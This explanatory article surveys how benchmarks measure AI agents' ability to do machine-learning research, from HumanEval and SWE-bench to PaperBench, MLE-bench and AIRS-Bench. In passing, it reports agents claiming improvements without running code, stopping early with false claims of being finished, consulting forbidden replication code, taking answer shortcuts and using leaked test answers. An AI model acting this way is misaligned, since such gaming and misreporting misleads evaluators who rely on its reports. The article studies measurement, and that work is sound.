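# Measuring how well AI systems can do machine learning research

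## What is being measured, and how have the tests changed since 2021?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which people train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Machine learning research is the search for better ways to do that training. Its products include large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write text and computer code. Once these models could write code, AI companies, independent evaluators and academics began to measure how much machine learning research the models could do. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In the best-known coding benchmark of 2021, the tasks were to write functions a few lines long. By 2026 some evaluators were giving a model the central question of an unpublished paper and six days to answer it.

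### What the work consists of

A researcher wants to improve a small image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories such as "cat" or "lorry". She starts by choosing a question, such as whether the program would learn more if it also saw a mirrored copy of every photograph. She then designs an experiment to answer it, which might mean training the program several times with the mirrored copies and several times without, since training runs that start from different random numbers end at slightly different accuracies. She writes the code and runs the training, which takes minutes for a toy program and can take weeks for a large one. Then she analyses the results to judge whether, for example, a gain of half a percentage point in accuracy is a real improvement or luck. Finally, she writes up the work so that other people can check it and build on it.

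Most of the hours in that story go into engineering, which means making a specified thing work. Research in the narrow sense is deciding that mirroring was worth trying and judging what the half point shows. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws a similar line between two jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep the runs from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. The jobs overlap, and engineering also takes plenty of judgement. The distinction still matters for measurement, because a computer can check whether code works far more easily than whether a question was worth asking.

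Developers want this measurement partly because their own safety rules depend on it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says that the ability to complete software engineering tasks alone is a key component of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Governments have reason to want it because, as Toner and colleagues warn, AI research could speed up enormously inside a few companies with almost no sign of it outside.

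### The parts of a test

Suppose an evaluator tells a language model to raise the classifier's accuracy as far as it can in eight hours. A language model only produces text, so the evaluator adds software, called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to a computer terminal, returns the output, and keeps a record of earlier steps. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which reads the training script, changes a setting, starts a run, checks the accuracy, and repeats the process until it submits an answer or the eight hours run out. The agent works in an environment, a sealed computer set-up that contains everything it can use (the photographs, the script, the processors, and the instructions) and that the evaluator can recreate exactly for the next agent.

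A scaffold can do more than pass messages. For *MLAgentBench* (2023), a test much like this example, Huang, Vora and colleagues built a scaffold that required the model to fill in a form before each action, with entries for reflection, a research plan and a fact check. They included the fact check because in early trials models would edit a file and then report an improvement without running it. The choice of scaffold also affects scores. On a 300-task version of the coding test SWE-bench, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 56.7%, 58.3% and 60.3% with three different scaffolds, according to leaderboard figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

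When the eight hours are over, the agent submits its classifier's predictions for photographs whose correct categories the evaluator has kept out of the environment. A short program called a verifier compares the predictions with the correct categories and prints an accuracy. This check is inexpensive and hard to dispute, but an accuracy of 93% doesn't show whether the agent understood why its change worked. To grade that, the evaluator would ask for a written explanation and mark it against a rubric, a list of specific requirements, often with weights. The rubric might require that the agent trained with and without the change and that it repeated the runs. Human experts can do the marking, but slowly. A cheaper option is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the work and awards the points. Toner and colleagues describe AI companies using language models as judges on a massive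 scale, for tasks such as grading solutions and filtering training data.

If the photographs come from a popular public collection with many training recipes online, a model that has read those recipes can get a high score by recalling them. Evaluators call this contamination, meaning that the test's tasks or answers are in the model's training data or available to it online. The classifier does improve, which is enough for someone who only wants a better classifier, but the score can't be used to predict how well the agent would do where no recipe exists.

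Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure, so it depends on the claim. The example is a fair test of whether an agent can improve a given classifier within a working day, but a weak test of machine learning research, even without contamination. The evaluator has already chosen the question and the measure of success, so the agent does only the work in between.

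### Coding tests, and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Tests of coding came first, since code is easy to check. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, each with a written description and an average of 7.7 automatic checks called unit tests. In one problem, the model must write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd ones in even positions, which can be done in one line. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, solved none. Researchers had mostly graded such code by its resemblance to a reference answer, but Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did, so they ran the code instead.

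With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. To estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, Chen and colleagues generated *n* = 200 attempts, counted the number *c* that passed, and computed

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the 200 are all failures. A problem on which 2 attempts in 200 pass therefore contributes 1% to the single-attempt score and about 75% to the 100-attempt score. The larger number also assumes that somebody holds the unit tests and can pick out the attempt that passes. With a later version of Codex, choosing among 100 attempts by the model's own confidence gave 44.5%, against 77.5% when the tests did the choosing.

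Contamination was already a concern, so Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand. Codex had trained on a large share of the code on GitHub, the site where programmers publish their projects, and more than ten projects there contained solutions to problems from one well-known programming contest. But HumanEval stopped being useful as a measure of progress because scores reached the maximum. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the top score is 100%, for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and researchers had by then moved on to harder tests.

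Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued in *SWE-bench* that most coding test problems are self-contained and take only a few lines to solve, unlike the everyday work of software engineers. They collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that programmers had accepted, that resolved a reported fault or request, and that came with at least one test which failed before the change and passed after it. The model gets the report and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a change that passes the tests. The human fix averages 33 lines. The best model at first publication, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Even when it was given exactly the files that the human programmer had edited, it solved only 4.8%.

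Some of the difficulty came from reports too vague to act on and tests so specific that correct fixes failed them. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers began quoting the score whenever they released a model. According to Stanford HAI, the best result rose from 4.4% at the end of 2023 to 71.7% on the Verified set by early 2025.

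On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. Progress had slowed, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In some, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In others, the tests check work that the description leaves out, such as requiring fixes for three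 faults when the description mentions only one.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the set. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so a leading score of 80.9% was already close to that. Some models also solved tasks they should not have been able to solve, including 31 that GPT-5.2 solved and OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a fact from outside the task, that a certain parameter appeared around version 4.1 of Django, a web programming toolkit.

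OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks. For certain tasks, each could reproduce the human fix or details of the problem statement word for word. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked, so it could have leaked them. OpenAI used a second model to check for leaks in the cases of strong contamination, and people then read the examples that OpenAI published. These examples don't show how often the models could reproduce such material. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for recall by comparing older problems with newer ones, and took the small difference for most models as a good sign. But Claude 2 scored under 5% on both groups, so the comparison could hardly have shown much.

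OpenAI has a stake in how *SWE-bench Verified* is judged. A rival's model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored about 76.8% to lead Stanford HAI's February 2026 ranking, which compares models on one common scaffold. But the evidence against the test includes OpenAI's own model, and Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### From fixing code to running experiments

A model could score 100% on SWE-bench without training anything. In the same month of 2023 that SWE-bench appeared, Huang and colleagues introduced 13 tasks in which the agent runs machine learning experiments. One task, which closely matches the running example, is to improve the accuracy of a starting program on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The agent gets a description, starter files and, for most models, up to 50 actions and five hours. A run succeeds if the final result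 beats the starting program's by at least 10%, and each agent gets eight runs per task.

In the paper's later results, the agent with the highest success rate used Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. It succeeded in 37.5% of runs overall and in five of its eight runs on CIFAR-10. It succeeded every time at predicting house prices, a beginners' exercise, but never at training a small language model from a limited body of text. Other models tended to make the CIFAR-10 classifier worse the longer they worked on it. The ranking also depended on the score used. GPT-4 had a lower success rate, 19.2%, but the largest average improvement, mostly because of a single task.

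Huang and colleagues included recent competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, so that some tasks would postdate the models' training, and they stress that success fell to 0% on some of these. These failures do not prove that the agents relied on memory for older tasks. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 87.5% of runs on one of the four recent competitions, and it failed every time on two tasks about making code run faster, where the age of the data does not matter. The four contests may also not postdate that model's training, since all had opened by May 2023, well before its release.

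The tests introduced in 2024 were closer to professional work. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published studies from their code and data, MLE-bench enters agents in 75 Kaggle competitions, and RE-Bench gives agents and human experts seven research engineering problems with time limits. The 2025 tests covered larger pieces of research. In PaperBench, agents rebuild a paper's results from scratch. In MLRC-Bench, they take on open research competitions, and in MLR-Bench, they carry a study from idea to manuscript, with instructions that include a ban on invented data.

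Many of these tests, and newer ones such as PostTrainBench (2026), in which agents improve small language models, still use a verifier to score results against a fixed measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out much of what researchers do. An agent can raise a score by trial and error, but no verifier can score the choice of a hypothesis or the decision to abandon an approach and start again. So they gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. The agents had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The findings were not on the web or in any training data, so the agents could not have seen them before. The agents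 did all of the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them.

AI companies have also begun to publish evidence from their own work. The tasks are as realistic as possible, but outsiders can check very little of the evidence. Toner and colleagues found that what the public knows about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from these companies. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page document that OpenAI published on the model's capabilities and safety.

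## Can AI systems reproduce published research?

Published papers make good test material because their results are already known. Suppose the researcher who tried mirrored photographs publishes her finding that they raise her classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point. An evaluator could ask an agent to rerun her experiment, which means getting her code and data to work on another computer and reading off the accuracy. The evaluator could instead ask the agent to rebuild the experiment by writing the code from scratch, using only the paper's text. A third task is to extend the work with an experiment she did not run, such as testing whether mirroring also helps a program that reads handwritten digits, where a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2.

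By 2026, agents nearly always succeeded at rerunning the papers in the best-known test. In an April 2026 comparison where agents had to rebuild papers from the text, the best average score was about a third of the available marks.

### Rerunning a paper's own code

People also often fail to reproduce a paper's results when they rerun its code. In a 2022 challenge, independent researchers tried to reproduce 28 machine learning papers that came with code and data, and fully succeeded with 18. Often the authors have not recorded which versions of the software libraries they used, and newer versions break the code.

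Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who compiled those figures, built *CORE-Bench*, a test based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. They took the papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers share code and data that others can run, and reproduced each one by hand three times. Then they wrote questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a neural network after its tenth pass through the data. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly, and its numerical answers must fall within the range predicted from the three manual runs.

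Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. At the easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the medium level, it gets a Dockerfile, which specifies how to rebuild the software environment the code needs, and instructions for using it. At the hard level, it gets the code, the data and the README file, so it must install the software and work out which command to run.

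Siegel and colleagues used half the papers to develop their agents and the other half to test them. Their best agent combined GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a scaffold they had adapted to the test. It solved 60% of the easy tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. On hard tasks, agents often tried to install the same library repeatedly until they reached the $4 spending limit. Raising the limit to $10 increased the success rate on the development papers only from 26% to 31%.

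Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, cites this test in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) as evidence that AI is starting to speed up its own development. According to the company, AI systems reproduced roughly 20% of the results in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark (scored close to 100%) fifteen months later.

The group behind CORE-Bench considers the benchmark solved, but better models were only part of the reason. In late November 2025, the group reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the hard tasks with the group's own scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then got 78% from the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for its models, and noticed grading errors. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post the group published on 3 December, lists nine faulty tasks. In eight, the automatic grading had rejected answers that the group judged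 correct on manual review. The ninth needed a data set that had disappeared from the web, so the group dropped the task. These corrections raised the score to 95% without any change to the agent. Nobody had spotted the faults earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

Hand-checking an agent's failures can only raise its score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who include several of CORE-Bench's creators, checked the successes as well. They searched the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a results file in the paper's materials without running anything. After repairing or removing these tasks and adding ten new ones, they had 39. The top agent solved all of them, and several others missed only one. With so few tasks, a perfect score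 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 91%. But the best agents also scored at or near 100% on 19 further tasks, most of them from physics, engineering and economics, fields the original test left out, so shortcuts can't explain the high scores.

Agents have mastered a narrower task than the one Anthropic describes, in which the model has to "rerun everything". Siegel and colleagues chose only papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, and they asked about a few results from each. They compared the agent's answers with the code's output, not with the numbers printed in the paper, so a pass doesn't show that the paper is right. People had already managed to rerun every paper on the list. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear selection bias and describes another test, REPRO-Bench, in which the agent must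 judge how far a social science paper's main findings hold up, on a scale from 1 to 4. Agents still did poorly on it.

A small trial by Nadgir and colleagues comes closer to everyday conditions. Five of its authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers, without knowing whether the result could be reproduced. They did 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without generative AI, each limited to three hours. The sessions without the agent lasted about 2.1 times as long, and five of them hit the limit, while no agent session did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent needed no help after a person had started it. The participants knew which condition they were in and had a stake in the study. The trial also measured speed more than correctness, since nobody had verified the right answers independently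 of the papers.

### Rebuilding a paper from its text

An agent can pass CORE-Bench without understanding a paper's method, because the authors' code already implements the method. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents without that code. This OpenAI benchmark uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning selected for special presentation. The agent gets a paper's text and some clarifications from its authors, and must write code that reproduces the experimental results. It may search the web, but it may not open the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Ten of the 646 runs broke this rule and scored zero. The evaluators then run the agent's code on a fresh computer, so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

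To grade such an attempt, Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its original authors, which took several weeks per paper. The rubric, which the agent never sees, is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Below it are the separate contributions, which are split into more detailed requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. These final requirements are the leaves, and the 20 rubrics have 8,316 of them. Some leaves require that the code for an experiment looks correct, some that the experiment ran, and some that its result matches the paper's.

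Each leaf scores 1 or 0. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the requirements directly below it,

*s* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ),

where the *s* values on the right are the scores of those lower requirements and the *w* values are their weights. The weights reflect how important a requirement is to the paper, which may have little to do with how hard it is to meet. Here is how a rubric for the paper on mirrored photographs might turn out:

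| Branch | Weight | Leaves, with weight and outcome | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training programs | 3 | Correct code with mirroring (1, pass); correct code without it (1, pass) | 100% |
| Comparison on the main photo collection | 5 | Correct code (1, pass); all runs completed (1, pass); half-point gain appears (2, fail) | 50% |
| Comparison on a second collection | 2 | Correct code (1, pass); all runs completed (1, fail); gain appears (2, fail) | 25% |

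The final score is (3 × 100% + 5 × 50% + 2 × 25%) / 10 = 60%, even though the agent reproduced neither of the paper's two findings. Starace and colleagues deliberately gave partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. So a score of 30% doesn't mean that the agent reproduced 30% of a paper's results.

Experts needed tens of hours to mark a single attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues used an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, at about $66 per attempt. For each leaf, the judge reads the paper, the rubric and the ten submission files it selects as most relevant, then passes or fails the leaf. To check the judge, the team marked attempts at five papers by hand. The judge agreed with the human marking on about 83% of leaves, compared with 48% for random guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were right with the share of true passes it found,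 was also 0.83. In a rubric with hundreds of leaves, random errors mostly cancel out, but a consistent bias towards leniency or severity would not. Starace and colleagues say the judge is less accurate than a human expert, and they leave for future work how it would handle submissions written to fool it.

They also measured how well people do by recruiting eight people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in machine learning. Each person was assigned the papers they felt most confident about. Three people attempted each of four papers, working part-time over up to four weeks, and after the first week only the best of the three continued. One of the four remaining attempts stopped at 24 hours. On the other three papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model averaged 26.6%. The model was ahead at the start, but its score barely changed after the first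 hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

This baseline favors the humans in one way, because it compares the best of three human attempts with the agent's average. But participants could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so the human score does not measure unaided work. Their 48 hours also include time when experiments ran unattended.

In the main 2025 experiment, which covered all 20 papers with a limit of 12 hours each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. o1 scored 13.2%, and the four other models scored 6% or less. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. A scaffold that prevented them from stopping early raised o1's score to 24.4%.

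Scores on the full test have risen since, though much more slowly than on CORE-Bench. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, ran agents on all 20 papers with 24 hours for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 29.5% with Codex, now the name of the company's coding scaffold. The team's own system, AiScientist, had the highest average, 33.7%, running on a model called GLM-5. In AiScientist, several agents divide up the work and record their progress in shared files. Scores varied widely between papers. GPT-5.5 scored 57% on a paper about adapting image models to new tasks, and 1.5% on one about why models forget skills during further training.

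It is hard to say how much of the rise since 2025 is real progress, because Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of o3-mini, doubled the time limit and ran the agents on a different processor. In the basic scaffold from 2025, GLM-5 scored 22.6%, hardly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. These figures don't show whether GLM-5 is little better at this task than a model from 2024 or the new judge is stricter.

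Chen and colleagues' scores for the best 2025 agent (21%) and the human experts (41%) aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average over 20 papers and the second covers only three. For the same reason, we can't conclude from the 33.7% score that agents are still behind people. We would need agent and human scores on the same three papers, from the same judge. Developers have also released newer models since April, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which Kirgis and colleagues tested in the summer.

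Some PaperBench scores come from PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that Starace and colleagues also released. In this version, nobody runs the agent's code, and the judge marks only the leaves about code. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match), so a high mark for code that looks right is a poor guide to whether the experiments would work. Researchers still use Code-Dev. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, reports Code-Dev scores on a subset of the papers, with the baseline agents limited to an hour. The reason is that the full test is expensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one full evaluation at about $832 with their judge.

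### What a replication leaves out

Extending a paper is harder to test, because the result of a new experiment isn't in the paper. The evaluator has to run the experiment first and keep the result private, or find experts who can grade whatever the agent produces. Kirgis and colleagues used expert graders when they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. This task is more open than extending a paper whose method the agent can read. The agents proposed research directions close to those in the papers, but they tested their ideas on small handmade or synthetic data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. They used less than half of their model budget.

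Few of these mistakes are possible in a replication. The paper provides the question, the data, the experiments and the result to aim for, and its authors have already discarded the ideas that failed. A replication therefore tests whether an agent can read a technical text, turn it into working code and keep going when things break.

Those skills still matter for new research. Siegel and colleagues point out that researchers often have to reproduce earlier methods to compare their own with them. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is work of this kind. Big ideas, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says that Claude now excels at this. If that is right, an agent with no talent for choosing questions could still speed up the field a great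 deal.

The argument is plausible, but Anthropic supports it by describing how its own field advances, not by measuring how researchers spend their time. "Try again" also includes deciding what to try, and Anthropic itself says people are still better at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

The PaperBench scores raise a further doubt. According to the argument, agents can do specified work such as rebuilding a paper, but in April 2026 the best agent earned a third of the marks. This seems to conflict with the finding by Kirgis and colleagues that agents did all the engineering for their own studies without help. Newer models may partly explain the difference. Those agents could also choose experiments they were able to finish, while an agent rebuilding a paper has to reproduce the experiments in the original paper.

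## How do AI systems score in machine learning competitions and against published records?

An agent that replicates a paper knows which result it should get, but an agent in a competition knows only how the organisers will measure its result and has to find a good method itself. Suppose the researcher with the image classifier published her photographs, kept some of the correct categories secret and offered a prize for the most accurate program. Evaluators could later place an agent in the final ranking and compare it with the human entrants without recruiting any experts. But they couldn't choose who had entered or how long anyone had worked.

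### Medals on Kaggle

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions, including one on predicting how mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 break down and another on finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls. The team estimates that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution to 22 of the problems in under two hours, excluding training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the remaining 15 would take longer.

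The agent gets 24 hours and one graphics processor. It trains a program and submits a file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues had to rebuild many of the test sets, usually by setting aside 10% of the public training data. They then worked out where the agent's score would have placed it on the original leaderboard and awarded medals by Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams:

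| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |

An agent can win a bronze medal in a contest with 80 teams by placing 32nd, which means beating only 60% of the field. In a contest with 2,000 teams, it has to beat 90%, even though the sliding scale is supposed to make a medal equally hard to win in every contest.

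The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. The best agent in 2024, which combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with a scaffold named AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts and beat the median entrant in 29.4%. When it had eight attempts at each competition and needed only one to succeed, its medal rate rose to 34.1%. It averaged seven gold medals per pass through the 75 competitions, and a person needs five to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues qualify this comparison because some of the original contests gave no medals and the model often had newer tools than the entrants did.

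OpenAI's *mle bench* code page also has a leaderboard, whose latest entries are from February 2026. The last column below covers MLE-bench Lite, a set of the 22 easiest competitions for evaluators who can't afford the full test.

| Scaffold | Model | Date | Running time | Medals, all 75 | Medals, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | Oct 2024 | 24 hours | 17.1% | 35.9% |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | May 2025 | 24 hours | 31.6% | 55.0% |
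| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | Sep 2025 | 12 hours | 35.1% | 68.2% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | Feb 2026 | 12 hours | 61.3% | 80.3% |
| Disarray | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro together | Feb 2026 | 24 hours | 77.8% | 90.9% |

Disarray's entry has a warning mark because its makers reported that the agent uses leaked test answers. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files reveal the answers. Those four could add at most 5.3 points to Disarray's score, so they can't explain all of its 16-point lead over MLEvolve, but the list may be incomplete. MLEvolve has no warning mark and took half the time, so its 61.3% is the safer figure to quote. Even at that figure, the medal rate more than tripled in sixteen months.

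Scores on Lite are much higher but less reliable. Five of its 22 competitions are on OpenAI's list of known faults. In three of them, the top score is so close to the median that a tiny change in accuracy can win or lose a medal. Scores on smaller selections are even harder to compare. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.7%, close to Disarray's 90.9%, but its system entered only seven Lite competitions, once each, and won six medals. One fewer medal would have lowered the rate to 71.4%.

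Medals also hide a lot of progress. An agent that climbs from the 5th percentile of a hard competition to the 55th still has no medal. For this reason, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, prefer the percentile rank,

*P* = 100 × (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of entries and *R* is the agent's place. First place gives 100 and last place gives 0. They tested their system, AIRA2, on 30 of the 75 competitions. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro with eight processors for 24 hours, it had an average percentile rank of 81.5, ahead of a rival system, CobraAgent, at 72.7. By medal rate, CobraAgent was ahead, with 78.9% against 72.2%, though chance could explain a difference of that size. AIRA2 won far more gold medals (41.1% of attempts against 16.7%). So CobraAgent was at least as good at finishing well, and AIRA2 was better at finishing near the top, with eight times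 as many processors as most of its rivals.

AIRA2's results varied widely between competitions. After 24 hours, a version running on Gemini 3.0 would have come first in four competitions on every run, but it ranked around the 5th percentile in a contest about working out a smartphone's location.

### Closing the gap to the winner

Competent use of known methods is often enough to win a Kaggle medal. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) wanted problems that call for new methods, so for *MLRC-BENCH* they chose seven competitions hosted by machine learning and data mining conferences between 2022 and 2024. The tasks include forecasting rain from satellite data, merging several language models into one, and making a model forget part of its training data. The agent starts from a simple working solution, the baseline, and has five hours to improve on it, or ten for the rain task.

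The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry that the agent closes:

score = 100% × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline).

If the baseline is right 60% of the time, the best human entry 80% and the agent 62%, the agent has closed 0.02 / 0.20 = 10% of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry. An agent that makes the baseline worse gets a negative score, with no lower limit.

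The best agent, which used Google's experimental model gemini-exp-1206, closed an average of 9.3% of the gap across the seven tasks. This figure is generous because Zhang and colleagues gave each agent eight attempts per task and reported the best one. About two-thirds of the average came from rain forecasting, where the agent closed 43.1% of the gap. It closed 12.9% on one other task and less than 6% on each of the remaining five.

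Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last, averaging −5.2%, although it had the best result on most tasks. The scores have no lower limit, so one very low score can determine a model's place in a ranking by average. Claude scored −94.7% on the forgetting task, where it treated removing the unwanted data and preserving useful knowledge as separate goals. On the other six tasks, it averaged 9.7%, almost level with Gemini's 9.9%.

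Zhang and colleagues also gave one model, GPT-4o, ideas from published papers and the top entrants' reports. It closed 3.5% of the gap with these ideas and 5.4% without them, so a lack of good ideas was not its only problem. They then had an LLM judge rate how innovative the agents' methods were, and found that the ratings tracked performance poorly. An evaluator who relied only on these ratings could reward ideas that sound original but don't work.

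All the models in this study date from early 2025 or earlier. The best Kaggle medal rates have more than tripled since 2024, so 9.3% is a poor guide to what current agents would score.

### Beating a published record

Most research problems never become competitions, but many have a published record, which is the best result any paper has reported on a standard data set. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with such records on 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers. The tasks include predicting the properties of molecules, solving mathematical word problems and forecasting demand for shared rides. The agent gets the data and the scoring program, but it doesn't get starting code, the record or the method that achieved it. It has 24 hours on one processor.

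Some of these tasks measure accuracy, where higher is better, and others measure error, where lower is better. To average them, Lupidi and colleagues first transform each result *s* by its distance from the best possible value,

φ(*s*) = −log₁₀ |*s* − optimum|,

and then rescale it so that the worst result from any agent counts as 0 and the published record as 1:

score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(record) − φ(worst)).

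Suppose the best possible accuracy is 1.0, the record is 0.95, the worst agent reached 0.50 and the agent being scored reached 0.90. Then φ is 1.00 for the agent, 0.30 for the worst agent and 1.30 for the record, so the score is (1.00 − 0.30) / (1.30 − 0.30) = 0.70. A linear scale would give (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.89, which makes the agent look almost as good as the record although it makes twice as many mistakes. The logarithmic scale measures the factor by which error falls relative to the worst agent, which is ten for the record and five for the agent.

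The choice of scale also affects scores on real tasks. On one molecule task, the agents averaged 0.68 on the linear scale and 0.32 on the logarithmic scale.

The logarithmic scale fits research better, because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove, but its scores grow without limit near the optimum. In the example, an accuracy of 0.99 would score 1.70, and a perfect result would have an infinite score. On both scales, the zero point can also shift when a new agent enters. If an agent with an accuracy of 0.10 entered, the first agent's score would rise from 0.70 to 0.76 even though its work hadn't changed.

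Scores from different tests can't be compared, even when both seem to run from 0 to 100. On *MLS-Bench* (2026), a set of 140 research problems, 100 is the theoretical optimum and the best human method usually scores around 50. The best human methods average 42.6 over the whole test. An agent that scored 42.6 would match them on MLS-Bench, but the same score on MLRC-Bench would mean it had closed less than half of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry.

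Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold, with at least ten runs per task. Fewer than 60% of runs produced a valid submission. The average score was 0.24, counting failed runs as zero. At least one run beat the record on four tasks, and no agent matched it on the other sixteen. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss models, which were well behind the strongest models of February 2026.

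The best of the four wins was on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The record holders had trained one language model, RoBERTa, and reached 90.5% accuracy. The agent reached 93.1% by training RoBERTa and a second model, DeBERTa, and then training a small third program to weigh their answers. On another task, working out what a pronoun refers to, the agent beat a record from 2020 by training a newer model in the ordinary way, which is useful but doesn't require a new idea.

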